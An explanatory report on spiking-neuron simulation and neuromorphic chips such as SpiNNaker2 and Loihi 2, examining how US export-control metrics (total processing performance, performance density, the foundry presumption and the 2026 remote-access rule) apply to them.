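# Neuromorphic and neural-simulation hardware under AI chip export-control metrics

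## Neural simulation, its special machines, and US chip controls

The United States restricts exports of advanced computer chips, chiefly to slow China's military use of artificial intelligence. Its rules rate a chip mostly by peak arithmetic, meaning the multiplications and additions the chip could perform each second if every circuit were busy. That measure suits graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips on which companies train most AI models. Neuroscientists simulate networks of nerve cells, sometimes on GPUs and sometimes on purpose-built machines, and these simulations do little arithmetic for the amount of data they move. Do the export rules cover the purpose-built machines, and is peak arithmetic a sensible way to rate them?

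### A model neuron

A nerve cell, or neuron, has a voltage across its outer membrane that input from other cells raises or lowers. When the voltage passes a threshold, the neuron emits a spike, an electrical pulse about a millisecond long. A given neuron's spikes all look much the same, so information lies in whether and when they occur rather than in their shape. A spiking neural network is a computer model whose neurons likewise communicate by brief, discrete pulses.

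The usual starting point is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. Neuronal Dynamics' *Integrate-And-Fire Models*, a chapter of an online textbook, derives it by treating the membrane as an electrical capacitor that slowly loses its charge. One equation describes the voltage u:

τ · du/dt = −(u − u_rest) + R · I(t)

Here u_rest is the voltage at which the neuron settles without input, I(t) is the incoming current, R is the electrical resistance of the membrane, and τ is a time constant, around 10 milliseconds for a typical neuron. The first term on the right is the leak, which pulls the voltage back towards u_rest, and the second is the input. The model also has a threshold ϑ and a reset. When u reaches ϑ from below, the neuron fires and u drops at once to a lower value u_r, from which it again follows the equation.

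If a steady current is too weak, the leak balances it before the voltage reaches the threshold, and the neuron never fires. If the current is 1.5 times the minimum needed for firing, τ is 10 milliseconds, and the voltage resets to its resting value, the neuron fires every 11 milliseconds, or about 90 times a second. Modellers vary the model freely. *SuperNeuroMAT* (2026), which describes a simulator for spiking networks, mentions variants with a refractory period, a short pause after each spike during which the neuron cannot fire, and others with a constant leak, which takes less computation.

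### Synapses, synaptic events and time steps

A synapse is a connection from one neuron to another. A simple simulation stores each synapse as a table entry with the target neuron, a weight (how strongly a spike excites or inhibits the target) and a delay. A synaptic event is the delivery of one spike across one synapse, which changes the state of the receiving neuron.

Synaptic events vastly outnumber spikes. The field's standard benchmark, the "cortical microcircuit", models the tissue under one square millimetre of cortical surface, with about 77,000 neurons and 300 million synapses. Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators*, ran it for 15 minutes of simulated time and recorded some 223 million spikes, or about three per neuron per second. Each spike travels to 3,880 targets on average,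 so the network generates nearly a billion synaptic events per simulated second.

Most simulators advance time in small, fixed steps, often 0.1 milliseconds. With τ at 10 milliseconds, the leak during one step shrinks the distance from rest by one per cent, so a processor can update a neuron with a multiplication and a few additions. Schöfmann and colleagues divide the work of each simulation cycle into four phases:

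- Every processor updates its own neurons and notes which of them fired.
- It packs those spikes into a compact list.
- The processors exchange their lists.
- Each receiving processor looks up the synapses that belong to every spike on the list and adds their weights to the input of the target neurons, at the moment that the delay dictates.

Processors can work independently only for as long as the shortest delay in the network. After that they must exchange spikes, or a spike could arrive too late to have its effect. The last phase involves very little arithmetic. Because a spike either happens or does not, the processor fetches a weight from memory and adds it without multiplying. An event-driven simulator also does not process a synapse until a spike arrives there.

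### Brain emulation and AI training

Brain emulation, in the sense that matters for policy, is a simulation detailed enough to reproduce the functional behaviour of a particular brain. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, take a stricter line, which goes back to a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. For them a simulation only has to match the outputs of the original. An emulation has to produce those outputs through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of biological detail. Their example is a language model that someone trains on a person's diary. Such a model may imitate the writer's style very well, but if a user asks about a childhood memory that the diary omits, it will most likely invent one. An emulation would retrieve the memory, or report that none exists. (Most neuroscientists use "simulation" more loosely, for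 any run of a neural model on a computer, and that is the sense that fits the machines below.)

AI developers and brain-emulation researchers also build their networks differently. AI developers choose an architecture for its performance, feed the model enormous amounts of data, and adjust its weights step by step to reduce its errors. Emulation researchers record a living animal's brain activity, later slice and image the tissue to map its wiring, and then build a model whose connections follow the map. Some of them now also fit the unknown parameters of their neurons by gradient descent, the method used to train AI models. Zanichelli and colleagues decline to estimate how much computing this fitting takes, because it varies too much from project to project. A statement about what an emulation needs to run therefore does not cover everything a laboratory might need to build one.

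The field is still far from a human brain emulation. Complete synapse-level wiring diagrams exist for the roundworm *C. elegans* and the adult fruit fly, but the largest densely reconstructed piece of mouse brain is a cubic millimetre. Simulations already cover far more neurons than these maps do. One group used 14,000 GPUs for a model at roughly human scale, though with much simplified biology and no human wiring diagram to copy. Nobody knows how much biological detail is enough. If integrate-and-fire neurons prove too crude, modellers would move to the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, which track the separate flows of sodium and potassium through the membrane, or split each neuron into several compartments.

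### How engineers rate a chip

AI training consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers. The basic step is the multiply-accumulate (MAC), which multiplies A by B and adds the product to a running total C. By industry convention, one MAC counts as two operations. Bit length is the number of binary digits in each input number. Longer numbers are more precise but need more circuitry, and designers can often trade precision against circuitry. On SpiNNaker2, a chip from Dresden and Manchester, two neighbouring 8-bit MAC cells can combine to accept 16-bit numbers, which leaves half as many cells at twice the width. A fair score for a chip therefore has to account for both speed and bit length, as the US measure does.

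Arithmetic units are useful only when data reach them. Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes per second that processors can read from or write to memory. Small memories on the chip are fast regardless of the order in which data are requested, while the larger memories outside it are slower and work best when a program reads long, sequential blocks. The links between chips, called the interconnect, have their own bandwidth and also a latency, which is the delay that even the shortest message incurs. Latency greatly slows simulations that exchange many tiny messages.

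The last term concerns transistors, the switches that make up every circuit. In a planar transistor, current flows through a channel that lies flat in the silicon, under the electrode that switches it on and off. In a non-planar transistor, the channel stands up from the surface, typically as a thin fin, and the electrode wraps around several sides of it. This controls the current better and lets manufacturers make the transistor smaller. Manufacturers typically make non-planar transistors with processes labelled 16 nanometres or below. The distinction matters legally because the US measure of a chip's density counts only the area of logic with non-planar transistors.

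### The machines

Ordinary processors (CPUs) remain the most common home for neural simulations. Five other families of machine matter here.

GPU clusters are racks of GPUs connected by a fast network. Each GPU combines very fast arithmetic with fast external memory. The same cluster can train a language model or simulate a cortex.

Digital spiking chips contain many small processors, each with its own memory, that send spikes to one another as short messages. Intel's Loihi builds the neuron model largely into the circuitry, and the Hala Point machine combines 1,152 chips of the next generation, Loihi 2, according to *Brain-inspired AI for Edge Intelligence* (2026). SpiNNaker2 instead runs its neurons as software on 152 simple cores and sends each spike as a 40-bit packet. *The SpiNNaker2 chip* (Scholze, Partzsch and colleagues, 2026) also describes an array of MAC units in every core for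 running conventional AI networks. A chip for brain simulation can therefore include hardware for the kind of arithmetic that the export rule counts.

Analog chips use circuits whose continuous voltages behave like the voltage across a neuron's membrane, so they do not calculate the equation. Many are "mixed-signal", with analog neurons and digital spikes. The best-known line is Europe's BrainScaleS. According to *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2* (2025), both BrainScaleS and SpiNNaker owe much to the Human Brain Project, a European research programme whose explicit goals included brain-scale simulation.

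Wafer-scale processors occupy a whole silicon wafer, the disc that manufacturers normally cut into many separate chips. Leaving it uncut keeps very large numbers of cores and memories close together. Cerebras sells such a processor for AI, and *DarwinWafer* (2025) presents one for spiking networks. Schöfmann and colleagues ran the microcircuit on a smaller, related AI chip, Graphcore's IPU, in which each core has its own fast memory.

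Field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs) are chips whose circuits a user can rewire after manufacture. They let a research group build a machine for one network without paying for a new chip, but changing the neuron model may require regenerating the whole circuit design.

These families overlap. The earlier BrainScaleS machine was both analog and wafer-scale, and it used FPGAs to carry spikes off the wafer. *Characterization of Off-wafer Pulse Communication in BrainScaleS Neuromorphic System* (2026) covers this communication. People often use "neuromorphic" for any hardware whose structure follows neurons and synapses, usually with memory beside the processors. Calling a machine neuromorphic does not establish how much arithmetic it can do.

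### The export controls

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the export rules. Advanced computing chips fall under entry 3A090 of its Commerce Control List, and exporting them to a restricted destination generally requires a licence. BIS issued the first of the current controls in October 2022. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the controls aim to limit China's ability to use large-scale AI to develop weapons of mass destruction and advanced conventional weapons, by denying it the chips that train the most capable models. Nvidia and other designers responded with chips that stayed legally below the limits. BIS then rewrote entry 3A090 in October 2023, in the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). It dropped a test of interconnect speed, kept a measure of total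 processing performance (peak MAC speed weighted by bit length) almost unchanged, and added performance density (that figure per unit of chip area). In January 2026 BIS eased its review of licences for some chips bound for China, including Nvidia's H200. *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026), by the law firm Covington, sets out the conditions. In November 2026 BIS tightened the rules for data centres that rent significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains the change.

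### Two ways for the measure to go wrong

A measure that regulators designed for GPUs may fail to catch simulation hardware. Kashif, Hameed and Iqbal (2026), in *Governance at the Edge of Architecture*, warn that controls based on compute thresholds "may entirely miss neuromorphic chips". Their main evidence comes from NorthPole, an IBM chip with its memory beside its processors. A server with 16 NorthPole cards, running a small language model, produced about 73 times as much text per unit of energy as an Nvidia H100 GPU.

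I would not lean on that example, and the reader should not either.

The H100 was handling one request at a time, which leaves most of a GPU idle, while NorthPole handled 28. A language model needs multiply-accumulate (MAC) operations on any chip, and NorthPole performed them in 4-bit integer arithmetic, which the US measure includes. Kashif and colleagues also conflate two kinds of threshold. The European Union's threshold of 10^25 operations applies to the total used to train a model, whereas the export rule rates chips by how many operations they could perform per second, regardless of use. The paper's warning may still hold for chips without MAC units, but each chip has to be checked separately.

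The controls can also err in the opposite direction, by restricting emulation unintentionally. At the scale of mammal brains, Zanichelli and colleagues find that hardware runs short of memory capacity and interconnect bandwidth before it runs short of processing power. A laboratory might therefore buy GPUs for their memory, but the GPUs are controlled because of their processing power. How much this matters depends on which machines emulation will need, and the literature disagrees about that. Zanichelli and colleagues think that the largest AI clusters could run a simplified human brain. *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2* cites an analysis according to which even a modestly realistic simulation at human scale is far beyond today's supercomputers and probably requires neuromorphic hardware. If AI clusters are enough, limits on AI chips also limit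 emulation, but if emulation needs neuromorphic hardware, the effect depends on how the controls treat neuromorphic chips.

Export rules do not stop a laboratory in Boston from using the GPUs it has, but a domestic cap on AI hardware based on the same measure would. Some people who worry about advanced AI would like to slow it while emulation research continues, in the hope that emulated brains could make the arrival of more capable AI less dangerous. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* examines that hope. Slowing AI alone would require a measurable property that separates machines for emulating brains from machines for training AI. Peak arithmetic performance can separate them only if the two kinds of work differ in how much of it they need.

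## How the US rule scores a chip

BIS rates a chip by total processing performance (TPP) and performance density (PD). The definitions come from the technical notes to entry 3A090 as they appeared in August 2026 in the eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations.

### Total processing performance

The formula is short:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of MACs, in trillions per second, that a processing unit can perform. The formula multiplies this by 2 because each MAC counts as two operations. Datasheets normally count MACs the same way, so an exporter can usually just multiply the advertised TOPS (trillions of operations per second) by the bit length. In BIS's example, a chip that performs 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit integers scores 4,800, as does a chip that performs 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers.

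With a formula like this, most of the room for argument lies in what to plug in. BIS takes the rate to be the highest value that the manufacturer claims in its literature. If the memory is too slow to keep the arithmetic units busy, and a real program reaches only a tenth of that rate, the score stays the same. (A university laboratory with a research chip and no brochure would presumably have to count its MAC units and multiply by the fastest clock speed.)

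The bit length is that of the longer of the two numbers being multiplied, so a chip that multiplies 4-bit weights by 16-bit inputs counts as a 16-bit chip. The length of the running total has no effect, although designers commonly make it much longer than the inputs.

If a chip can work at several bit lengths, the exporter calculates TPP for each and keeps the highest. Some chips can also skip zeros in a table of numbers, and manufacturers often advertise the faster speed that results. For those chips, the exporter uses only the speed on dense tables, with no zeros skipped. Finally, the exporter adds up the scores of all the processing units on the chip.

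An imaginary accelerator's main array performs 100 trillion 8-bit MACs per second, so it scores 2 × 100 × 8 = 1,600. At 4 bits it runs twice as fast and scores the same, and at 16 bits it runs at a quarter of the 8-bit speed and scores 800. The exporter uses the highest score, 1,600, and ignores the doubled speed advertised for sparse matrices. The chip also has a few general-purpose cores that together perform 2 trillion 32-bit MACs per second. They add 2 × 2 × 32 = 128, so the chip's TPP is 1,728.

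This calculation does not include memory bandwidth, memory capacity or the speed of the chip's links. It also leaves out plain addition, which many simulators use to deliver a spike to a neuron, because a circuit that can only add does not perform a MAC.

### Performance density

The exporter calculates PD by dividing TPP by what BIS calls the "applicable die area". A die is a single piece of silicon, and one package can contain several. The applicable die area is the total area, in square millimetres, of the logic dies made with non-planar transistors.

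BIS added the performance density measure because sellers could get around a limit on TPP alone by selling more, smaller chips. A small chip made with a modern process has a low TPP but a high density, and a buyer with enough of them can match the performance of a large one.

When calculating performance density, BIS counts the whole area of a logic die, including any memory on it, but leaves out memory on separate dies because those are not logic dies. Two chips with the same arithmetic performance and the same amount of memory can therefore have quite different performance densities, depending on where the memory is. Neuromorphic designers usually put it right beside the processors, which enlarges the logic die and lowers the performance density.

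Dies with planar transistors also don't count toward the area. Presumably BIS did not want designers to lower a chip's density by adding cheap, older silicon. But TPP includes every processing unit on the chip, whatever kind of transistor it uses, which can produce odd results. For example, a package might have a planar die of 600 square millimetres that does all the arithmetic, for a TPP of 1,600, and a non-planar die of 50 square millimetres that contains control logic. Only the small die counts as area, so the PD is 1,600 / 50 = 32. If both dies used non-planar transistors, the PD would be about 2.5, so using the older technology for the large die raises the score by a factor of 13.

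### The thresholds

Two parts of entry 3A090 use these numbers. A chip falls under 3A090.a, the stricter part, if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its PD at least 5.92. It falls under 3A090.b if its TPP is between 2,400 and 4,800 and its PD between 1.6 and 5.92, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its PD between 3.2 and 5.92. (A third part, 3A090.c, covers high-bandwidth memory sold separately.) The conditions are easier to read as a grid, in which each range includes its lower end and excludes its upper end:

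| TPP | PD below 1.6 | PD 1.6 to 3.2 | PD 3.2 to 5.92 | PD 5.92 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1,600 | outside | outside | outside | outside |
| 1,600 to 2,400 | outside | outside | 3A090.b | 3A090.a |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | outside | 3A090.b | 3A090.b | 3A090.a |
| 4,800 or more | 3A090.a | 3A090.a | 3A090.a | 3A090.a |

The imaginary accelerator with a TPP of 1,728 could fall into any of the three categories depending on its die area, even though its arithmetic performance stays the same. On 250 square millimetres of non-planar silicon, its PD is 6.9 and it falls under 3A090.a. On 400 square milletres, its PD is 4.3 and it falls under 3A090.b. On 600 square millimetres, its PD is 2.9 and the entry does not cover it.

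Lithography machines print a chip's pattern in fields of at most about 858 square millimetres, and an ordinary die has to fit into one field. Even a die of that size has a PD of 2.8 at a TPP of 2,400, which puts it in 3A090.b. The practical TPP limit for a data-centre chip made from one non-planar die is therefore just under 2,400, and a chip near that limit needs a die of about 750 square millimetres. Packages with several dies can have a larger total die area.

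3A090.a and 3A090.b differ mostly in licensing. Two BIS licence exceptions, Notified Advanced Computing and Advanced Computing Authorized, let companies export some chips without applying for an individual licence. Of the data-centre chips in the two categories, only those in 3A090.b are eligible for these exceptions.

### Nvidia's H100

The H100, the GPU that Kashif and colleagues compared with NorthPole, has a TPP of about 15,800, according to TechPowerUp's *U.S. Cracks Down on China Renting AI GPUs Through Overseas Data Centers*. It performs 494 trillion MACs per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives 2 × 494 × 16 = 15,808. A datasheet would list that speed as 988 trillion operations per second. At 8 bits, the chip would have to perform twice as many operations per second to earn the same score.

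Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, a law firm's summary of an earlier rule, equates a quota of 790 million TPP with roughly 50,000 high-end AI GPUs. That works out to the same figure, 15,800 TPP per GPU.

The H100's TPP is more than three times the 4,800 threshold, so 3A090.a covers the chip regardless of its PD. The GPU's logic sits on one non-planar die, which cannot be larger than 858 square millimetres, so the PD is at least 18. With the same TPP, the chip would need nearly 2,700 square millimetres of non-planar die area to get below a PD of 5.92.

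### Which chips the thresholds apply to

Entry 3A090 covers integrated circuits with "one or more digital processing units", so a purely analog chip seems to fall outside it. BIS removed an earlier reference to analog units in 2023. A mixed-signal chip needs only one digital processor to meet the description, but it must also reach a threshold to be covered.

One of the notes lists kinds of chip that the entry includes: graphics and tensor processors, neural processors, in-memory processors, vision and text processors, accelerators, adaptive processors, field-programmable logic devices (which include FPGAs) and application-specific integrated circuits (chips designed for one purpose). Almost any neuromorphic chip fits at least one of these names, so calling a chip a brain simulator does not exempt it. A chip of a listed kind must still reach one of the thresholds, so a neural processor with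 a TPP of 50 is not controlled under 3A090.

A further note exempts many consumer and automotive chips. If the manufacturer neither designed nor marketed a chip for data centres, and its TPP is below 4,800, neither 3A090.a nor 3A090.b applies, however dense the chip is. Above 4,800, the chip falls under 3A090.a but is eligible for the two licence exceptions. This arrangement suits gaming cards but fits neuromorphic hardware less well. A spiking chip for a robot or a hearing aid is plainly not data-centre equipment, but a rack of spiking chips in a university computing hall looks much like it. Because the condition reads "designed or marketed", a manufacturer could also bring a robot chip under the density tests by later advertising it to data-centre operators.

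The scoring also stops at the edge of the chip. BIS has related entries for computers and circuit boards, among them 4A090, but these depend on whether the machine contains a chip that meets the 3A090 parameters. Suppose that a laboratory builds a computer from 1,000 chips, each with a TPP of 100. The machine's total is 100,000, the equivalent of six H100s, yet no chip in it comes anywhere near 1,600. Large spiking machines tend to look like this. Hala Point is an example of the architecture, whatever the score of each Loihi 2 chip turns out to be. (Separate and older entries rate whole computers by other measures.)

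### Chips with no non-planar transistors

Many research groups use older manufacturing processes because they are cheaper, and the resulting chips may have only planar transistors. Such chips have an applicable die area of zero, so their performance density, which is total processing performance divided by that area, is undefined. The notes to 3A090 do not address this case.

An exporter could read the omission in two ways. The first is that the chip has no performance density (PD), so it cannot have a density of "5.92 or more" and only the TPP threshold of 4,800 applies. The second is that its PD is unlimited, because PD grows without bound as the non-planar area approaches zero. Under that reading, every planar data-centre chip with a TPP of 1,600 or more would fall under 3A090.a.

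The first reading is better because a threshold needs a number to compare with, and dividing by zero does not give one. The second reading would also limit old technology more strictly than new, which is hard to reconcile with a density measure that BIS built around advanced transistors. Still, the first reading has an awkward result. The rule does not control a planar chip with a TPP of 1,600, but if the designer adds a small area of non-planar logic to the package, the density becomes enormous and the chip falls under 3A090.a. The hybrid package with a PD of 32 is an example. A company with such a product would do well to ask BIS for a formal classification before shipping it.

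The problem affects only data-centre chips with a TPP between 1,600 and 4,800 (200 to 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second), so how often it arises depends on how much arithmetic planar chips can do. A planar chip needs a lot of silicon and power to reach 1,600, and below that its area doesn't affect the result.

### A lower tier: 3A991.p

A chip that 3A090 does not cover may still fall under paragraph p of entry 3A991, which covers integrated circuits that no other entry specifies. A chip qualifies if it performs at least 8 TOPS or if it can exchange at least 150 gigabytes per second with other chips, counting both directions across all its inputs and outputs.

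The arithmetic test again counts MACs at their theoretical peak, doubles them and adds them up across the processing units, but it leaves out the bit length. Eight trillion operations per second therefore count the same on 4-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers. For an 8-bit chip, the limit corresponds to a TPP of 64, a twenty-fifth of the lowest threshold in 3A090. The paragraph also has no exemption for chips intended for use outside data centres.

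The data-transfer test resembles the interconnect criterion that BIS dropped from 3A090 in 2023. It excludes transfers to and from volatile memory, so a wide connection to ordinary external memory does not count, but links between processors do. A spiking chip with no MAC units could therefore come under 3A991.p if its links were fast enough, but it could not come under 3A090.a or 3A090.b.

Classification under 3A991.p has much milder consequences, since entries numbered in the 990s are among the least restrictive on the list. The neighbouring entry 3A992, which covers general electronic equipment, has an anti-terrorism control and a specific licence requirement for Pakistan. A classification in this range changes little for most buyers in most countries, although BIS has separate rules for sanctioned countries and military users.

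### What foundries must presume

A foundry, which manufactures chips to other companies' designs, may not know how fast a customer's chip will be or where it will end up. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) addressed this with a presumption, set out in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). BIS said members of the public had asked for more guidance on due diligence.

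The presumption applies to logic chips that a foundry makes with non-planar transistors or with a process labelled 16/14 nanometres or below. When the foundry, or a company that packages chips for others, wants to export such a chip, it must presume that the chip falls under 3A090.a and is meant for data centres. Other exporters don't have to presume this, so a designer who exports the finished product calculates TPP and PD instead.

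In the August 2026 text of the eCFR, the foundry can overcome the presumption with a statement from the chip's designer, such as a datasheet, that gives the TPP and PD and shows that the chip is below the limits. BIS accepts the statement only from designers it has approved or authorised. Until 31 December 2026, a company counts as authorised if it has its headquarters in Taiwan or in one of two groups of countries made up mostly of US allies, has no parent in China or another arms-embargoed country, and agrees to supply information that the foundry passes on to BIS. After that date, a company must also have applied for approval, and its authorisation ends 180 days after it applies unless BIS has approved it by then.

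The other way is to count transistors. If the foundry packages the chip outside Macau and the arms-embargoed countries, it can attest that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors. An approved packaging company can do the same. For packages without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion for exports completed in 2027 and to 40 billion from 2029. The text gives no separate figure for 2028. To get the count, the foundry multiplies the area of each die by the number of transistors its process can fit in a square millimetre, then adds the results. If the total is too high, it may estimate the number from the design file instead.

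The transistor count measures size, so it catches different chips from TPP. The usual memory cell on a logic die needs six transistors per bit, so about 625 megabytes of on-chip memory reach 30 billion transistors without any arithmetic circuits. A chip with thousands of simple spiking cores surrounded by memory could pass that mark with a TPP of almost zero. It would still be outside 3A090, but its foundry could not use the transistor count to justify shipping it and would need a statement from an approved or authorised designer. That would mean some paperwork for a well-known European laboratory, but a start-up in a country outside the favoured groups could be unable to get its chip shipped. Planar chips made with processes older than 16/14 nanometres, which include many research designs, avoid the presumption entirely.

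### The rule of November 2026

For years companies in China could rent chips they could not buy. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded in a 2009 opinion that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to the export rules, and it confirmed this in 2014, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, restricts such rentals considerably.

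An exporter now needs a licence to ship chips covered by 3A090 to any data centre in the world if it knows that the data centre will provide a significant amount of computing to a company that is headquartered, or whose parent is headquartered, in Macau or an arms-embargoed country such as China. "Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total, or about 760 H100s at 15,800 TPP each. TechPowerUp rounds this to 750 and gives 330 for the B200, a newer Nvidia GPU. Morrison Foerster explain that the total covers "linked data centers", so operators cannot avoid the limit by splitting the work among sites that function as one. A data centre that later takes on such a customer also needs a licence, and data centres that already had such a customer before the rule appeared have 90 days to get one.

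BIS exempts only commercial recommender systems, which suggest products or posts to users of a shop or social network, so brain simulation gets no exemption. A data centre renting 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company would be in the same position whether the company was modelling the cortex or training a language model. The simulation at roughly human scale used 14,000 GPUs. Any 14,000 chips from 3A090.a or 3A090.b exceed the limit, since each has a TPP of at least 1,600 and together they have at least 22.4 million. A data centre full of small spiking chips could rent them to anyone without triggering this control, whatever their combined TPP, because the licence requirement applies only to chips and machines that the advanced-computing entries already cover.

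BIS also changed which destinations need a licence. Since January 2025, the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule had formally required one to export 3A090.a chips anywhere in the world. The rule sorted countries into three tiers and gave those in the middle tier a quota of 790 million TPP, which an agreement between governments could double, according to Perkins Coie. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and has now formally rescinded it. According to Morrison Foerster, licences are again required for countries in BIS's groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, which cover national-security concerns, missile proliferation and arms embargoes. BIS added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because buyers there might pass chips on, though shipments to companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements. Foundries also lost some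 of their ways to overcome the presumption when the designer comes from a country that needs a licence.

None of this appears to alter how the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) scores a chip. The BIS summary describes changes concerning destinations, remote access, foundries and the end of the AI Diffusion Rule, but no new formula for TPP or PD. However, the rule amends the part of the regulations that contains entry 3A090, so anyone classifying an actual chip should check the amended entry before relying on the August figures.

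## Digital spiking chips under the rule

To calculate total processing performance (TPP), an exporter needs a chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulates (MACs), which designers of spiking chips seldom publish. Kashif and colleagues point out that these designers have tended to report synaptic operations per second, joules per task or spikes per neuron, and that each group has chosen the units that suit its own chip. Anyone calculating a spiking chip's TPP must therefore first decide how many MACs to count for each spike.

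### Counting a spike

When a spike arrives at a synapse with a weight of 37, a simple spiking chip adds 37 to the receiving neuron's input without multiplying, and otherwise does nothing. The eCFR notes define the rate as that of "multiply-accumulate computation (D = A × B + C)", so on a strict reading the chip's synapses score zero.

The notes can also be read more broadly, so that each synaptic event counts as a MAC. They refer to a computation, not a kind of circuit, and adding either 37 or nothing gives the same result as multiplying 37 by a one-bit number, 1 or 0, and adding the product. A one-bit multiplier is also a trivial circuit, since eight AND gates can multiply an 8-bit weight by a single bit. On this reading, the longest input to each MAC is the weight, so 8-bit weights give a bit length of 8.

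The strict reading fits the text better for a chip that can only add. But an exporter can usually avoid the dispute by checking that the score under the broader reading is also below the thresholds.

Counting skipped work raises the score much more. A spiking chip skips silent neurons and absent connections, and its maker may advertise the speed a conventional chip would need to do the same job in the same time. For example, a chip that delivers 1 trillion spikes per second across 8-bit synapses would score zero for them on the strict reading and 2 × 1 × 8 = 16 on the broad one. If one neuron in ten is active and the designers have removed nine connections in ten, the chip does a hundredth of the full network's work. Its maker could then advertise 200 trillion operations per second, which would score 1,600 and reach the lowest threshold in entry 3A090. For chips that process both sparse and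 dense tables, BIS counts only the dense rate, which rules out the advertised figure.

Some spiking chips clearly perform multiplication. In a chip with graded spikes, each spike carries a number, and the receiving core multiplies the weight by it. Other chips include multiply-accumulate (MAC) arrays for conventional AI. There is also no doubt about chips that run their neurons as software on ordinary processor cores, because the rule rates what a core could do, regardless of which operations the neural program uses.

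### SpiNNaker and SpiNNaker2

The first SpiNNaker chip, from the University of Manchester, has 18 simple ARM processor cores and uses an old 130-nanometre process, according to *Neuromorphic hardware for sustainable AI data centers* (2024). Scholze and colleagues give its clock speed as 180 MHz. If every core completed one 32-bit MAC per clock cycle, a generous assumption for such a core, the chip would perform 3.24 billion MACs per second and have a TPP of 0.2.

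The largest SpiNNaker machine has 1,200 boards with 48 chips each, for a total of just over a million cores, and could simulate roughly a billion neurons. Its combined TPP is about 12,000, less than that of one Nvidia H100.

SpiNNaker2 scores far higher, mainly because each of its 152 cores has an array of 64 MAC cells. At 300 MHz, the arrays perform 152 × 64 × 300 million = 2.92 trillion MACs per second. Counting each MAC as two operations, this matches the theoretical maximum of 5.837 TOPS (trillion operations per second) that Scholze and colleagues report, and gives a TPP of 47 at either 8 or 16 bits. The ARM cores add about 3 if each can complete one 32-bit MAC per cycle, for a total of about 50.

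The arrays are slower in practice, but this does not lower the export score. They reached 4.563 TOPS when multiplying large matrices, and the chip used only 16 to 19 per cent of its MAC capacity in fully connected layers, where every neuron receives input from every neuron in the previous layer.

The score also has little to do with how well the chip simulates neurons. SpiNNaker2 can handle more than 1.8 billion synaptic events per second on its ARM cores with time steps of one millisecond. Even if each event counted as an 8-bit MAC, the resulting TPP would be only 0.03, about 1,600 times less than the arrays contribute.

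The arrays can also help with spiking networks. *The SpiNNaker 2 Processing Element Architecture for Hybrid Digital Neuromorphic Computing* (2021) reports a hybrid network that uses them in a spiking context. *Fast Switching Serial and Parallel Paradigms of SNN Inference* (2024) covers two ways of running a spiking network on the chip, one suited to the ARM cores and the other to the arrays.

SpiNNaker2 uses a 22-nanometre process with planar transistors, so its performance density (PD) is undefined. This makes no difference, because the chip's TPP of 50 is far below any threshold. The machine in Dresden has about 35,000 of these chips in eight racks. Their combined TPP is about 1.7 million, about the same as 110 H100s, but the thresholds apply to each chip separately.

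### Loihi 2 and Hala Point

Intel's first Loihi chip sent binary spikes, and its synapses performed only addition. Loihi 2 also supports graded spikes, which carry an integer of up to 32 bits. According to Intel's *Taking Neuromorphic Computing to the Next Level with Loihi 2*, that integer "multiplies the weights of downstream synapses".

In *A Compute and Communication Runtime Model for Loihi 2*, Timcheck, Pierro and Shrestha (2026) treat "synaptic operation" as another name for a multiply-accumulate (MAC). In one of their tests, every neuron in one group sends a graded spike to every neuron in another, and the receiving core multiplies each spike's value by the weights and adds up the products. *Event-driven Robust Fitting on Neuromorphic Hardware* (2025) describes Loihi 2's synapse circuits as performing matrix-vector multiplication or convolution, both standard operations in AI. The chip's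 synapses therefore count even on the strict reading of the rule.

The best-known performance figure is for Hala Point, which Intel built for Sandia National Laboratories. Intel advertises up to 20 petaops (20,000 trillion operations per second) on conventional deep neural networks, and quotes the machine's energy efficiency for 8-bit operations. If the 20 petaops are also 8-bit, each of the machine's 1,152 Loihi 2 chips performs up to 17.4 TOPS and has a TPP of 139. The whole machine would have a TPP of 160,000, about the same as ten H100s. A Loihi 2 die measures 31 square millimetres and has non-planar transistors, so its PD would be 139 / 31 = 4.5. That is high enough for 3A090.b, but the chip's TPP is far too low.

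The advertised 20 petaops probably includes operations that the machine skips. In a footnote on its efficiency tests, Intel describes a network with only a tenth of its connections left and a tenth of its neurons active. The Next Platform's *Sandia Pushes The Neuromorphic AI Envelope With Hala Point "Supercomputer"* (2024) likewise calls the figure an "equivalent" for sparse networks. Intel also says that Hala Point can process 380 trillion 8-bit synapses per second. At two operations per synapse, that is 0.76 petaops, a twenty-sixth of the advertised figure. At this rate, the machine has a TPP of 6,080, and each chip has a TPP of 5.3 and a PD of 0.17.

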